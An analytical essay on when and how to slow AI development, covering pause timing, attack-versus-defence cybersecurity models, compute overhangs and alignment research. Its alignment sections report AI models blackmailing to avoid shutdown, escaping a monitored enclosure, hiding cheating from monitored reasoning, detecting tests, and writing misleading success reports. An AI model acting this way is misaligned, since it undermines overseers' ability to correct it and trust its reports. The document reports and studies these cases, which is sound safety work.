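Suppose the launch would carry a 20% risk today and safety work reduces it at 20% a year. With a background risk of 1% a year, people should launch once *p* falls to 4.8%, which takes 7.2 years. With a background risk of 0.1%, they should wait 18.5 years, until *p* is about 0.5%. The table also shows the best wait when safety work goes more slowly:

| Background risk per year | Safety work reduces risk at 20% a year | 5% a year | 2% a year |
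|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.5 years | 46 years | 72 years |
| 1% | 7.2 years | 3.6 years | Launch now |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |

Two people who agree completely about AI can disagree by decades about when to launch it, because one of them is more worried about other dangers. Their disagreement is larger when safety progress is slow, because a long wait is then worthwhile if the world is otherwise fairly safe but pointless if it is dangerous.

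Common estimates of the background risk are near the low end. Ord put the chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century at roughly 19%, about half of it from misaligned AI. The rest comes to around 0.1% a year, which is also the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. These are educated guesses, but the case for launching now at a 20% risk depends on a far higher background risk. If safety work reduces the AI risk by a fifth each year, the background risk would have to be at least 5% a year, and humanity would then have less than a 1% chance of lasting the century.

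Misjudging the background risk in either direction lowers the chance of survival. If people wait 18.5 years and the risk turns out to be 1% a year, their chance of survival is 83%, which is better than the 80% from launching immediately but below the 89% they could have had. If they wait only 7.2 years and the risk turns out to be 0.1% a year, their chance is 95% instead of 98%.

The background risk might change during a pause. If existing AI already helps people build weapons, each year of waiting is more dangerous than it would have been before that AI existed. Better defences could lower the risk again. The model also treats every world that survives as equally good, so it leaves out lasting tyranny.

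A government may see the choice differently from humanity as a whole. One that fears a 5% chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies would launch AI at a 20% risk, even if extinction from other causes were very unlikely. Safety research might lead such a government to launch sooner rather than at a lower risk. If a discovery cut the launch risk from 30% to 20%, the government would launch at once instead of waiting two years for the risk to fall to 20% without the discovery.

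### A pause that never ends

All these waiting times assume that people launch in the end. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (30 November 2026), wolajacy argues that they might not. AI progress, in this account, comes from steady improvement in computer chips and rapid growth in investment, and investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an AI winter, a period when money and interest drain away. Restarting would then be hard. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

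If chips keep improving through an AI winter, as wolajacy expects, building powerful AI keeps getting cheaper. That undermines the rest of this argument, because the winter then looks more like a long delay than a permanent end. The argument also conflicts with the common worry that a pause would create an overhang. And a slowdown need not stop investment, since Amodei's plan would let companies keep improving and selling their models.

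Law could make a pause permanent even if investors stayed keen. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. Governments may never lift them, and Barnett thought there was a considerable chance that an AI pause would also last indefinitely. But the Mechanize essay on determinism, which he co-wrote two years later, treats cloning as a special case because it gives nobody a quick advantage. Advanced AI would give whoever built it an enormous advantage, so there would be constant pressure to end a ban.

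In *Live disagreements with people around me* (10 November 2026), AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace had already rejected the fear of a permanent stop. She compares people with this fear to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, future people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace suspects that people who fear a permanent stop trust themselves to make good decisions but don't trust future people to do the same.

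Grace's point is persuasive about forgetting but weaker against Bostrom's swimmer, who remembers the water and keeps putting off getting in. But a pause can be worthwhile even if it might become permanent. Suppose it would cut the risk from launching superintelligence from 20% to 10%. If a permanent stop were as bad as extinction, the pause would still be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 11%. If life without superintelligence were half as good as life after a successful launch, that limit would be 25%.

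## The view that the order of inventions matters more than the speed

Some researchers think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast progress is overall. They want protective technologies to be in use before the dangers they protect against appear. A pause on frontier AI, for example, would still let people improve vaccines. If these researchers are right, two paths with the same speed and the same endpoint can differ greatly in safety.

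### From nanobots to AI

Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that governments could ban a commercially valuable technology completely, and with some technologies a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how quickly different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies safer.

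Bostrom's main example was microscopic robots that copy themselves and could destroy the biosphere. He argued that defences should be in place before many independent powers can build such robots, because a technology is very hard to contain once many people have it. Likewise, vaccines, drugs and sensors should come before new biological weapons. He considered a technology that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country developed it.

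Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). The principle covers technologies that defend against a danger, technologies that make a risky technology safer, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk. Their precedent is clean energy. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues point out in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024) that people have advanced low-emission technologies to limit climate change.

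In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more political version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants defences that don't require people to hand more power to a central authority. He argues that where attacking is easy, people either live in constant danger or accept a protector who may then rule them permanently. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect it a day after scientists publish its genetic sequence, and air filters already slow its spread. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

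### What a single score hides

In the made-up example of three paths, capability was a single number. Suppose that number is the average of two skills, breaking into software and repairing it, and that each skill becomes useful in practice at 60 points. Developers could perfect either skill first and then the other. The average might rise at the same rate in both cases, by 20 points a year, and reach 100 after five years. But if repair comes first, it becomes useful after 1.5 years and attack after four, which gives defenders a head start of two and a half years. If attack comes first, attackers get that head start instead.

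The two skills are closely related, because both begin with finding a flaw. An attacker turns the flaw into a way of breaking in, while a defender writes a repair, which organisations then have to test and install. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, measures the danger from a known flaw by the time between these two results:

days exposed = days until the repair is installed − days until a working attack exists

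If the repair comes first, the exposure is zero. In the table, which uses invented figures, a repair originally takes 10 days to write and another 50 to install everywhere.

| What AI makes ten times faster | Attack ready after | Repair installed after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 days | 60 days | 15 |
| Every step on both sides | 4.5 days | 6 days | 1.5 |
| Attacking and writing repairs, but not installing them | 4.5 days | 51 days | 46.5 |
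| Writing repairs only | 45 days | 51 days | 6 |

AI is equally good at attacking and at writing repairs in the second and third rows, but people are exposed 31 times as long in the third because installing the repairs takes as long as before. The average speed of AI progress doesn't show this difference.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a similar comparison. In its example, 2.06 attacks succeed per unit of time without AI. If AI makes both attackers and defenders four times as fast, the figure rises to 8.24, four times as many. Flaws also appear four times as fast, so each flaw leads to as many attacks as before. If the defenders' capacity stays the same while everything else speeds up, the figure rises to 13.23.

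A speed-up that looks equal can also favour attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, and attackers leave once they have used it. The average number of attacks on a flaw stays finite only if defenders discover flaws faster than the group of attackers grows and have enough spare capacity to repair them at that pace. With made-up rates, if each attacker attracts three more a month and leaves at a rate of two a month, the group grows at a rate of one, and defenders who discover flaws at a rate of two a month stay ahead. If AI quadruples both recruitment and discovery but attackers leave no sooner, the group grows at a rate of ten, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of only eight.

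Finding flaws faster can even hurt defenders if repairs don't keep up. Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems in which AI raised the rate of discovery up to tenfold, and both the backlog of known flaws and the damage grew. In one test at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity still left about 66% of the network compromised, weighted by importance. Isolating systems from one another alone left 83% compromised, and doing both left 62%. The simulation's settings were not measured from a real network, so the percentages are less informative than the finding that repair capacity can be the bottleneck.

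### Attack and defence in 2026

The evidence from 2026 suggests that repair and deployment are bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that attackers have a lasting advantage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI has contributed to faster and larger attacks, mostly by speeding up familiar methods. AI's effect on how often attacks happen is unknown, because better detection might explain some of the recorded increase. Cosandal and colleagues cite one campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws and broke into a real system in under four hours, faster than most organisations can install a repair.

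Defenders did better in controlled contests. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper that argues for defence run by AI agents, reports 23 contests in which AI defenders repaired 54.3% of flaws and AI attackers gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases. But that lead was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, as real defenders usually must.

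Attackers can also waste defenders' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a language model can write a convincing but false report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to check it. Attackers can also hide new flaws inside supposed repairs, at about a thousandth of the cost of defending against this. According to the paper, defensive AI may eventually restore the balance, although attackers can trick defensive agents too.

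Some of the delay comes from institutions. The safety report notes that AI tools have no standard quality tests, so defenders find it hard to adopt them where reliability is essential. Attackers don't have this constraint. The real situation therefore partly resembles the third row of the table, and better standards might help defenders more than a better model would.

### Which abilities will automation speed up?

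Automated AI research could change the order of inventions even if nobody intends it to. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that it may speed up some abilities more than others. If forecasting is easier to automate than help with biological weapons, governments could be better at predicting attacks by the time that help reaches any given level of danger. But safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. For instance, an AI system that hides its misbehaviour can make failed safety research look successful.

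Nobody yet has good data on which effect is larger. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track how quickly they are automating safety research compared with capabilities research. Companies could start by testing AI systems on research tasks and surveying their own staff. Randomised trials comparing people with AI would take more work.

MacAskill wants governments to choose the order deliberately. His Forethought paper *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, published in January 2026 as work in progress, criticises plans to put all frontier AI under one international project because they would hold back the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous ones. He would give the project a monopoly only on very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered viruses.

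Companies could train other large models, either with permission and supervision or under a law that forbids only the dangerous abilities. MacAskill thinks governments could enforce this because few companies can afford such training runs, and inspectors could work inside those companies. The law wouldn't need a perfect definition of a forbidden ability, just as laws against financial fraud don't list every way of committing it.

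Governments would meanwhile speed up what MacAskill calls "artificial wisdom", meaning AI that helps people forecast, compare policies, reason about ethics, negotiate and learn. They could fund it with grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy systems that meet a given standard. He argues that companies would accept this more readily than a general ban, and that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use the helpful systems. A country can even benefit when a rival has some of these systems, such as AI that finds treaties that benefit both sides.

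### Can anyone choose the order?

Most AI abilities can be used for both attack and defence, so people can't simply invent the defensive use first. AI that finds flaws, for example, helps whoever uses it. Chan and colleagues reply that the outcome depends on whether defenders put such abilities to use before harmful uses spread. In the third row of the table, suppose attackers and defenders would each find the flaw as soon as they got the AI. Defenders who got it 47 days before attackers would have the repair installed before an attack was ready. Developers can create a head start like this by giving vetted organisations access first, but it lasts only until attackers steal the model or obtain one as good.

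General models make the order harder to control, because one training run can improve coding, biology and persuasion together. MacAskill's plan depends on keeping some of these abilities apart. He concedes that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things, and that this could be too hard to prevent. A reader of the paper also doubted that anyone could clearly define which AI meaningfully automates AI research. MacAskill thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more risk from dangerous abilities in return for the helpful ones. That is plausible for a system that can do little besides forecast, but much less plausible for a general model that also forecasts well.

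Determinists doubt that people can steer technology at all. Yet by the Mechanize essay's own estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after there was enough computing power to do so. Two years is a short delay in the history of technology, but it is about 16 times the head start that defenders needed in the example. Dafoe is sceptical about path-dependence in technology, but he, Sandbrink and their co-authors find that people can sometimes foresee the effects of technologies and change their relative timing, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

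People may be able to change the order of inventions and still not do it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that Buterin does not say which market changes would steer technology towards defence, and that markets often supply too little safety because its benefits go to everyone. One answer is to give somebody the power to steer. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, partly so that its holder could speed up less profitable uses and ban especially dangerous ones. It also insists that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence. Even so, such a monopoly is the kind of central power that Buterin hoped good defences would make unnecessary.

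A period in which attackers are ahead might not lead to disaster. Chan and colleagues mention the disputed argument that nuclear weapons have kept the peace because using them would be catastrophic for everyone. But that kind of deterrence is unlikely to work on attackers nobody can identify.

### When order becomes a question of speed

The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling was that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't build all these defences in time just by speeding up the good technologies. They would also have to slow down the dangerous ones.

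Buterin's first answer is legal liability, perhaps even for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it in advance. Although he prefers to change the order of inventions, he would want a way to slow everything down if liability were not enough. This would mean being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

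Whether faster progress helps depends on which technology comes first. Imagine an attack and a defence that are six months apart at today's pace of progress, and let the defence take two months to deploy however fast AI improves. People are exposed from the time the attack becomes available until the defence is in place:

| Speed of progress, compared with today | Exposure if the defence comes first | Exposure if the attack comes first |
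|---|---|---|
| Same | None | 8 months |
| 2 times | None | 5 months |
| 6 times | 1 month | 3 months |
| 12 times | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |

Faster progress shortens the time between the invention of an attack and the invention of its defence. This helps if the attack comes first, because people wait less time for the defence, but it hurts if the defence comes first, because they have less time to deploy it before the attack arrives. Bostrom made the first point in a 2002 paper. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, partly because superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first self-replicating weapons and adequate defences.

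Getting the order right saves eight months of exposure at today's pace, but only one month at twelve times that pace. As progress gets faster, the exposure approaches two months in either order, so the order matters less. If deployment sped up at the same rate, however, a defence that came first would always be ready in time. The order can therefore matter more than the speed as long as the gap between inventions is long compared with the time needed for deployment. Otherwise, people who care about the order also have to care about speed. MacAskill's choice to restrict AI that automates AI research reflects this, since that ability is the most likely to shorten every other gap.

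## Does learning to align AI depend on time or on stronger models?

Methods for aligning AI are among the protective technologies that have to be ready in time, so it matters what progress on them depends on. It might depend on calendar time, because ideas take time to develop and test regardless of which models exist. It might depend on access to more capable models, because weaker ones don't show the problems that need solving. Or it might depend on the amount of research labour, which AI systems could increasingly supply.

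The made-up example of three paths covered time and access. To add labour, suppose people working alone learn 1 unit a year, and AI researchers raise this to 20 units a year once capability passes 80.

| What safety learning depends on | Early-fast path | Steady path | Late-fast path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Access to models above 60 | 44 | 26 | 14 |
| AI labour, available above 80 | 162 | 48 | 19.5 |

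Access to strong models and labour both favour the early-fast path, but a developer can buy more labour. On the late-fast path, AIs that can do research are available for only the last half-year. Running about 15 times as many of them would match the early-fast total, provided that they could divide the work. More copies can't make up for a lack of access, because even a thousand copies of a weak model don't show how a strong one behaves. A pause of a few months near the end might be long enough if labour is what matters, but it would achieve very little if time is.

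### Flaws that only stronger models have

Some flaws appear only once a model can act on its own, so researchers who had only chatbots to study could not have observed them. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's model, Claude, did this. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. That was enough while people mostly used models for chat, but it didn't carry over to models that use tools and pursue tasks by themselves.

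Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The original model misbehaved 22% of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

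A very different dataset worked equally well with 1/28 as much text. The user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI is never tempted. This training also improved Claude's results on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

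The study is good evidence that access to stronger models matters, but only up to a point. Anthropic needed models capable enough to have the problem, but it found the remedies mainly by experimenting on Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, not on its strongest models. Much of the work was trying one dataset after another. This fits a capability threshold, like the jump in learning at 60 in the example, above which researchers can keep learning for some time even if models don't improve. Amodei assumes something similar when he argues for slowing down now.

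Nobody knows whether the remedies will work on much stronger models. Anthropic has used them on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and they call aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. In December, Lindsey (2026) gave a more discouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings. Lindsey reported that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so the advice dataset may be an exception. By then, more than a year had passed since the blackmail experiments and Anthropic had stronger models, but the underlying difficulty remained.

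### Are stronger models harder to study?

Access to a stronger model helps only if researchers can tell what it is doing. They currently rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Based on those tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

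One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about six. A model with this ability could also plan something harmful without writing the plan down.

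AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated enclosure while a monitoring program watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. According to 凤凰网科技, this was the weakest enclosure, the model was running without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. Counting those runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

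Developers can make written reasoning less informative by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61% rarer, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, hidden cheating roughly quadrupled while openly discussed cheating fell by about a tenth, so anyone relying on the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved slightly.

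Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in *CoT Monitoring*. A little pressure on a model's written reasoning made it behave better, but too much taught it to hide its intentions. Careful developers can avoid this, though a company in a hurry is presumably more likely to make this mistake. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says that if written reasoning stops being useful for monitoring, the company expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is misaligned.

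A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about methods for understanding AI. Anthropic had also trained the model on scenarios much like the blackmail test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, so that an audit before its release would be more informative.

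AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by late 2026 a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. OpenAI sees a similar trend in its own models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The 96% figure makes good test results less reassuring, but it isn't a rate of deception, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

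One finding gives more reason for optimism. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, found that about 90% of the neurons in an open model called Qwen3-32B seemed to have one main function, according to Africa's (2026) summary in *David Africa's Shortform*. Researchers have often assumed that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make them very hard to read. If Cammarata's result holds generally, researchers could inspect a model directly without having to trust what it writes.

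testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the technique works on their models, whose designs are secret. The discovery also did not depend on a stronger model. Qwen3-32B had been public for more than a year, and what was new was the way Cammarata looked at it.

Stronger models have more of the flaws that researchers need to study, but they are also becoming better at concealing them. That could reverse the advantage of the early-fast path. Suppose models below a capability of 60 have too few of these flaws and models above 80 hide them too well, so people learn 5 units a year between those levels and 1 unit a year everywhere else. The steady path then yields 18 units and the other two yield 12 each, because both pass through that range in half a year.

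### Can AI do the research?

AI already does part of the alignment work. In the study by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude wrote the dilemmas, drafted the advice and revised its drafts to fit its constitution. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Anthropic has also automated the search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Its goal was a system that could match hundreds of outsiders who had been searching for jailbreaks in return for rewards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early.

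Jailbreaks are easy to check because a prompt either gets past the safeguards or it doesn't. Much alignment research has no such test, and AI systems are not reliable judges of their own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that wrote reports convincing reviewers they had accomplished something when they hadn't. This occasionally worked even on reviewers told to look for that kind of cheating. When AI systems arranged reviews of their own work, the instructions they gave reviewers sometimes led to much milder criticism. Redwood Research found that reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress.

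Suppose AI systems propose 100 alignment methods, of which 20 work. Reviewers who accept 90% of the good methods and 10% of the bad ones would accept 26, about 70% of which work. If persuasive reports led them to accept half of the bad ones, they would accept 58, of which 31% work. They would seem to have learned more than twice as much, but they would know less about which methods to trust. Reviewing ten times as many proposals would not change either percentage.

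A misaligned AI might also do alignment research badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a study of how to guard against this, as well as cases in which leading models falsified labels used for monitoring AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* relies on people being able to check such research. One reader objected that once AI is smarter than people, they will have to test it with questions whose answers they don't know.

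Even trustworthy AIs doing alignment research would have to wait for some things. Large training runs take weeks or months, some kinds of misbehaviour appear only after long use, and developers everywhere would need time to understand and adopt a new method. A research programme might take people ten years, with eight spent on work that AI can speed up and two on waiting. AI that works ten times as fast would shorten it to 2.8 years, and AI that works a hundred times as fast would shorten it to about 2.1. No amount of labour could shorten it to less than two years, so the results would come too late if takeoff lasted only one.

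Nobody has measured how much of alignment research consists of this kind of waiting, and some of the waiting may be avoidable. Mathematicians, for example, can agree on a new proof within months, and a clever experiment on a small model may replace a long one on a large model. The evidence from AI research as a whole is mixed. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research, although AI had automated parts of it. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests an acceleration, but it concerns capabilities, not alignment.

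### The order in which a model learns

The path could also affect the models themselves. In 2022 Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, contrasted training processes with low and high path-dependence. The first kind produces much the same model whatever the model learns first, perhaps because it favours simple solutions. In the second, what a model learns early affects what it learns later, and two models with equally good scores may have different goals.

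If training is highly path-dependent, the timing of alignment training matters. Hubinger worried about a model that understands its training before it acquires the goals its developers intended. It might then behave well just to get through training. Since its scores would already be good, further training would do little to change its real goals.

The effects of early training can last. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small version of Claude on documents about its constitution before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, and the two kinds of training worked better together. Unwanted influences can last too. The researchers think Claude blackmailed people partly because it treated the scenario it was given as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when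 the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the character it had learned to play.

A lesson can last even if the order of training doesn't matter. In Page's ordinary urn, every ball stays for good, but it makes no difference when someone added it. To test for path-dependence, researchers would need to give two copies of a model the same material in different orders and compare the results. The reinforcement-learning experiment didn't do this, because the constitutional documents always came first.

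Even if training is highly path-dependent, developers can train each new model from scratch in the best order known at the time. A hasty early period would then not affect the final system. But it could if each generation helps to train the next, as Claude did when it wrote and revised the advice dataset. A hidden flaw in one model could then enter its successors' training data. On an early-fast path, the inherited flaw could outweigh years of later learning, as permanently fixed safety methods did in the made-up example.

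How worrying this is depends partly on how well aligned today's models are, which specialists disagree about. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged most of them to be pretty well aligned, though he remained very worried about future ones. The title of Redwood Research's essay states the opposite view of current models.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could compare the effects of time, access and labour by planting hidden flaws in models of different strengths and asking teams to find and remove them. Some teams would get a stronger model, some more months with the same model, and some more AI labour. A second group that knew the flaws would check the results. The most important measurement would be whether a method developed on one generation of models also worked, unchanged, on the next.

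If teams working with older models kept finding methods that also worked on newer models, time would matter most. If discoveries came quickly after each new model and then stopped, as Bostrom assumes in his case for a late pause, access to stronger models would matter more. If ten times as much AI labour removed flaws nearly ten times as fast, without a rise in false reports of success, developers could make up for much of the time lost on a fast path. The waiting period that Amodei proposes for new models would be a good time to run the first trials.

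## Does slowing down now make later progress faster?

A pause gives researchers more time only if developers don't make up the delay afterwards. It might leave an overhang, because factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. When the pause ended, developers could use several years' worth of both at once, and people might have less time with dangerous systems than if nobody had paused.

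### What builds up during a slowdown

AI improves mainly because developers spend more on training, each dollar buys more computing power, and better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power. A slowdown can hold back any of these while the others advance, so there can be an overhang in investment, hardware or algorithms.

Suppose spending on training doubles each year, computing power per dollar grows by half, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective computing power then grows 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 times a year, or 81 times in two years. What a two-year slowdown leaves behind depends on what it stops:

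| What stops for two years | Growth during the slowdown | Growth available at once afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Increases in the computing power of training runs | 9 times | 9 times |
| Training of any better model, while chip-making and research continue | None | 81 times |
| Research on algorithms, while training runs keep growing | 9 times | None |
| Everything, including chip-making | None | None |

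A cap on the size of training runs leaves money and chips unused, but developers can still adopt better algorithms as they find them. Under a ban on training better models, unused algorithms build up along with the money and chips. Lifland and colleagues, who suggest starting with a temporary ban of this kind, warn that companies might generate training data and save it for later, and that people would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

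The last row describes a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth goes into hibernation tonight and wakes up in twenty years. Nobody has made a chip or had an idea in the meantime, so people carry on from where they stopped, and takeoff is as fast as it would have been. Delay alone therefore creates no overhang. An early start doesn't always make takeoff slow, either. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, extremely powerful AI could arrive tomorrow, after a takeoff lasting one day. A policy's effect on takeoff speed depends on whether it holds back one ingredient while the others advance.

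Some overhangs also take longer to use than others. A developer can rent enough chips for a fairly large training run within days, but buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Money that piles up during a pause would therefore reach training runs gradually. A company could move chips it already owns from serving customers to training much sooner.

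### Catching up or carrying on

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for what happens when a pause ends. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a one-year pause delays everything after it by a year. Or developers might catch up with where they would have been without the pause.

Suppose capability is at 50 and rises by 10 points a year, and the dangerous range runs from 60 to 80. Developers pause for two years, either immediately or when they reach 70. The table shows how long they spend in the dangerous range:

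| Pause | If progress resumes at its old rate | If progress catches up at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 2 years |
| Two years, starting at 50 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Two years, starting at 70 | 4 years | 3 years |

With instant catch-up, an immediate pause ends with a jump from 50 to 70, which skips half the dangerous range. A pause at 70 ends with a jump out of the range, but by then researchers have spent three years in it. So pausing late is better in both columns, and pausing early can backfire if developers catch up. Bostrom also recommended a late pause, though his reason was that he expected safety research to be most productive then.

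AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two columns but doesn't know where. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* concludes that pauses are a poor way to gain time at the critical levels. It recommends adjustable restrictions on the computing power used for AI research, along with a tax on deploying AI above certain levels of capability.

### How a pause could backfire

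Holding back research on algorithms leaves no finished discoveries waiting, but it does leave more discoveries to make. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shows why this might matter. It adds up the three sources of progress on a logarithmic scale:

capability = log(spending) + log(computing power per dollar) + log(efficiency of algorithms)

Takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level. Its speed then depends on how much each source of progress can still be improved and how quickly AI can make those improvements. Algorithms matter most because they have the most room for improvement and improving them doesn't require building factories.

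Because takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, less progress from one source before then means more must come from another. For example, takeoff might start once AI has improved by a factor of 10^10, and algorithms alone might eventually provide a factor of 10^12. If algorithms and computing power have each contributed 10^5 when takeoff starts, algorithms can still provide another 10^7. If a pause on algorithm research means that algorithms have contributed only 10^3 and computing power 10^7, algorithms can still provide another 10^9. Developers would also have a hundred times as much computing power to run AIs that search for those improvements.

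When developers in the published model use up the available investment three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 powers of ten of effective computing power a year. Without the extra AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28, so they account for most of the effect. These speeds are not forecasts. Some of the model's settings are arbitrary, and the post warns that the work took only 33 hours. The post does not simulate a pause directly, but it argues that a pause on algorithm research would have a similar effect.

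This is a problem for Altman's argument that starting early makes takeoff slower. In the model, developers who hurry by buying more chips make takeoff faster, and only those who hurry by improving algorithms can make it slower. If spending would have reached its limit before takeoff, investing early doesn't change takeoff's speed, though it gives researchers more time with capable models. One reader objected that the model assumes a fixed investment overhang, while the real one doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. If so, spending early would use up an overhang that would otherwise keep growing, which would restore part of Altman's case.

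Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, would deliberately create a huge overhang of computing power. Governments would agree to hold back software progress from about 2030 while companies kept building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with firewood. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, takeoff would be about 25 times as fast as in 2030, and a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, takeoff would be about 600 times as fast and would last less than a day.

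More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt it. Researchers would publish new algorithms for a joint authority to approve or forbid, so anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use the forbidden ones.

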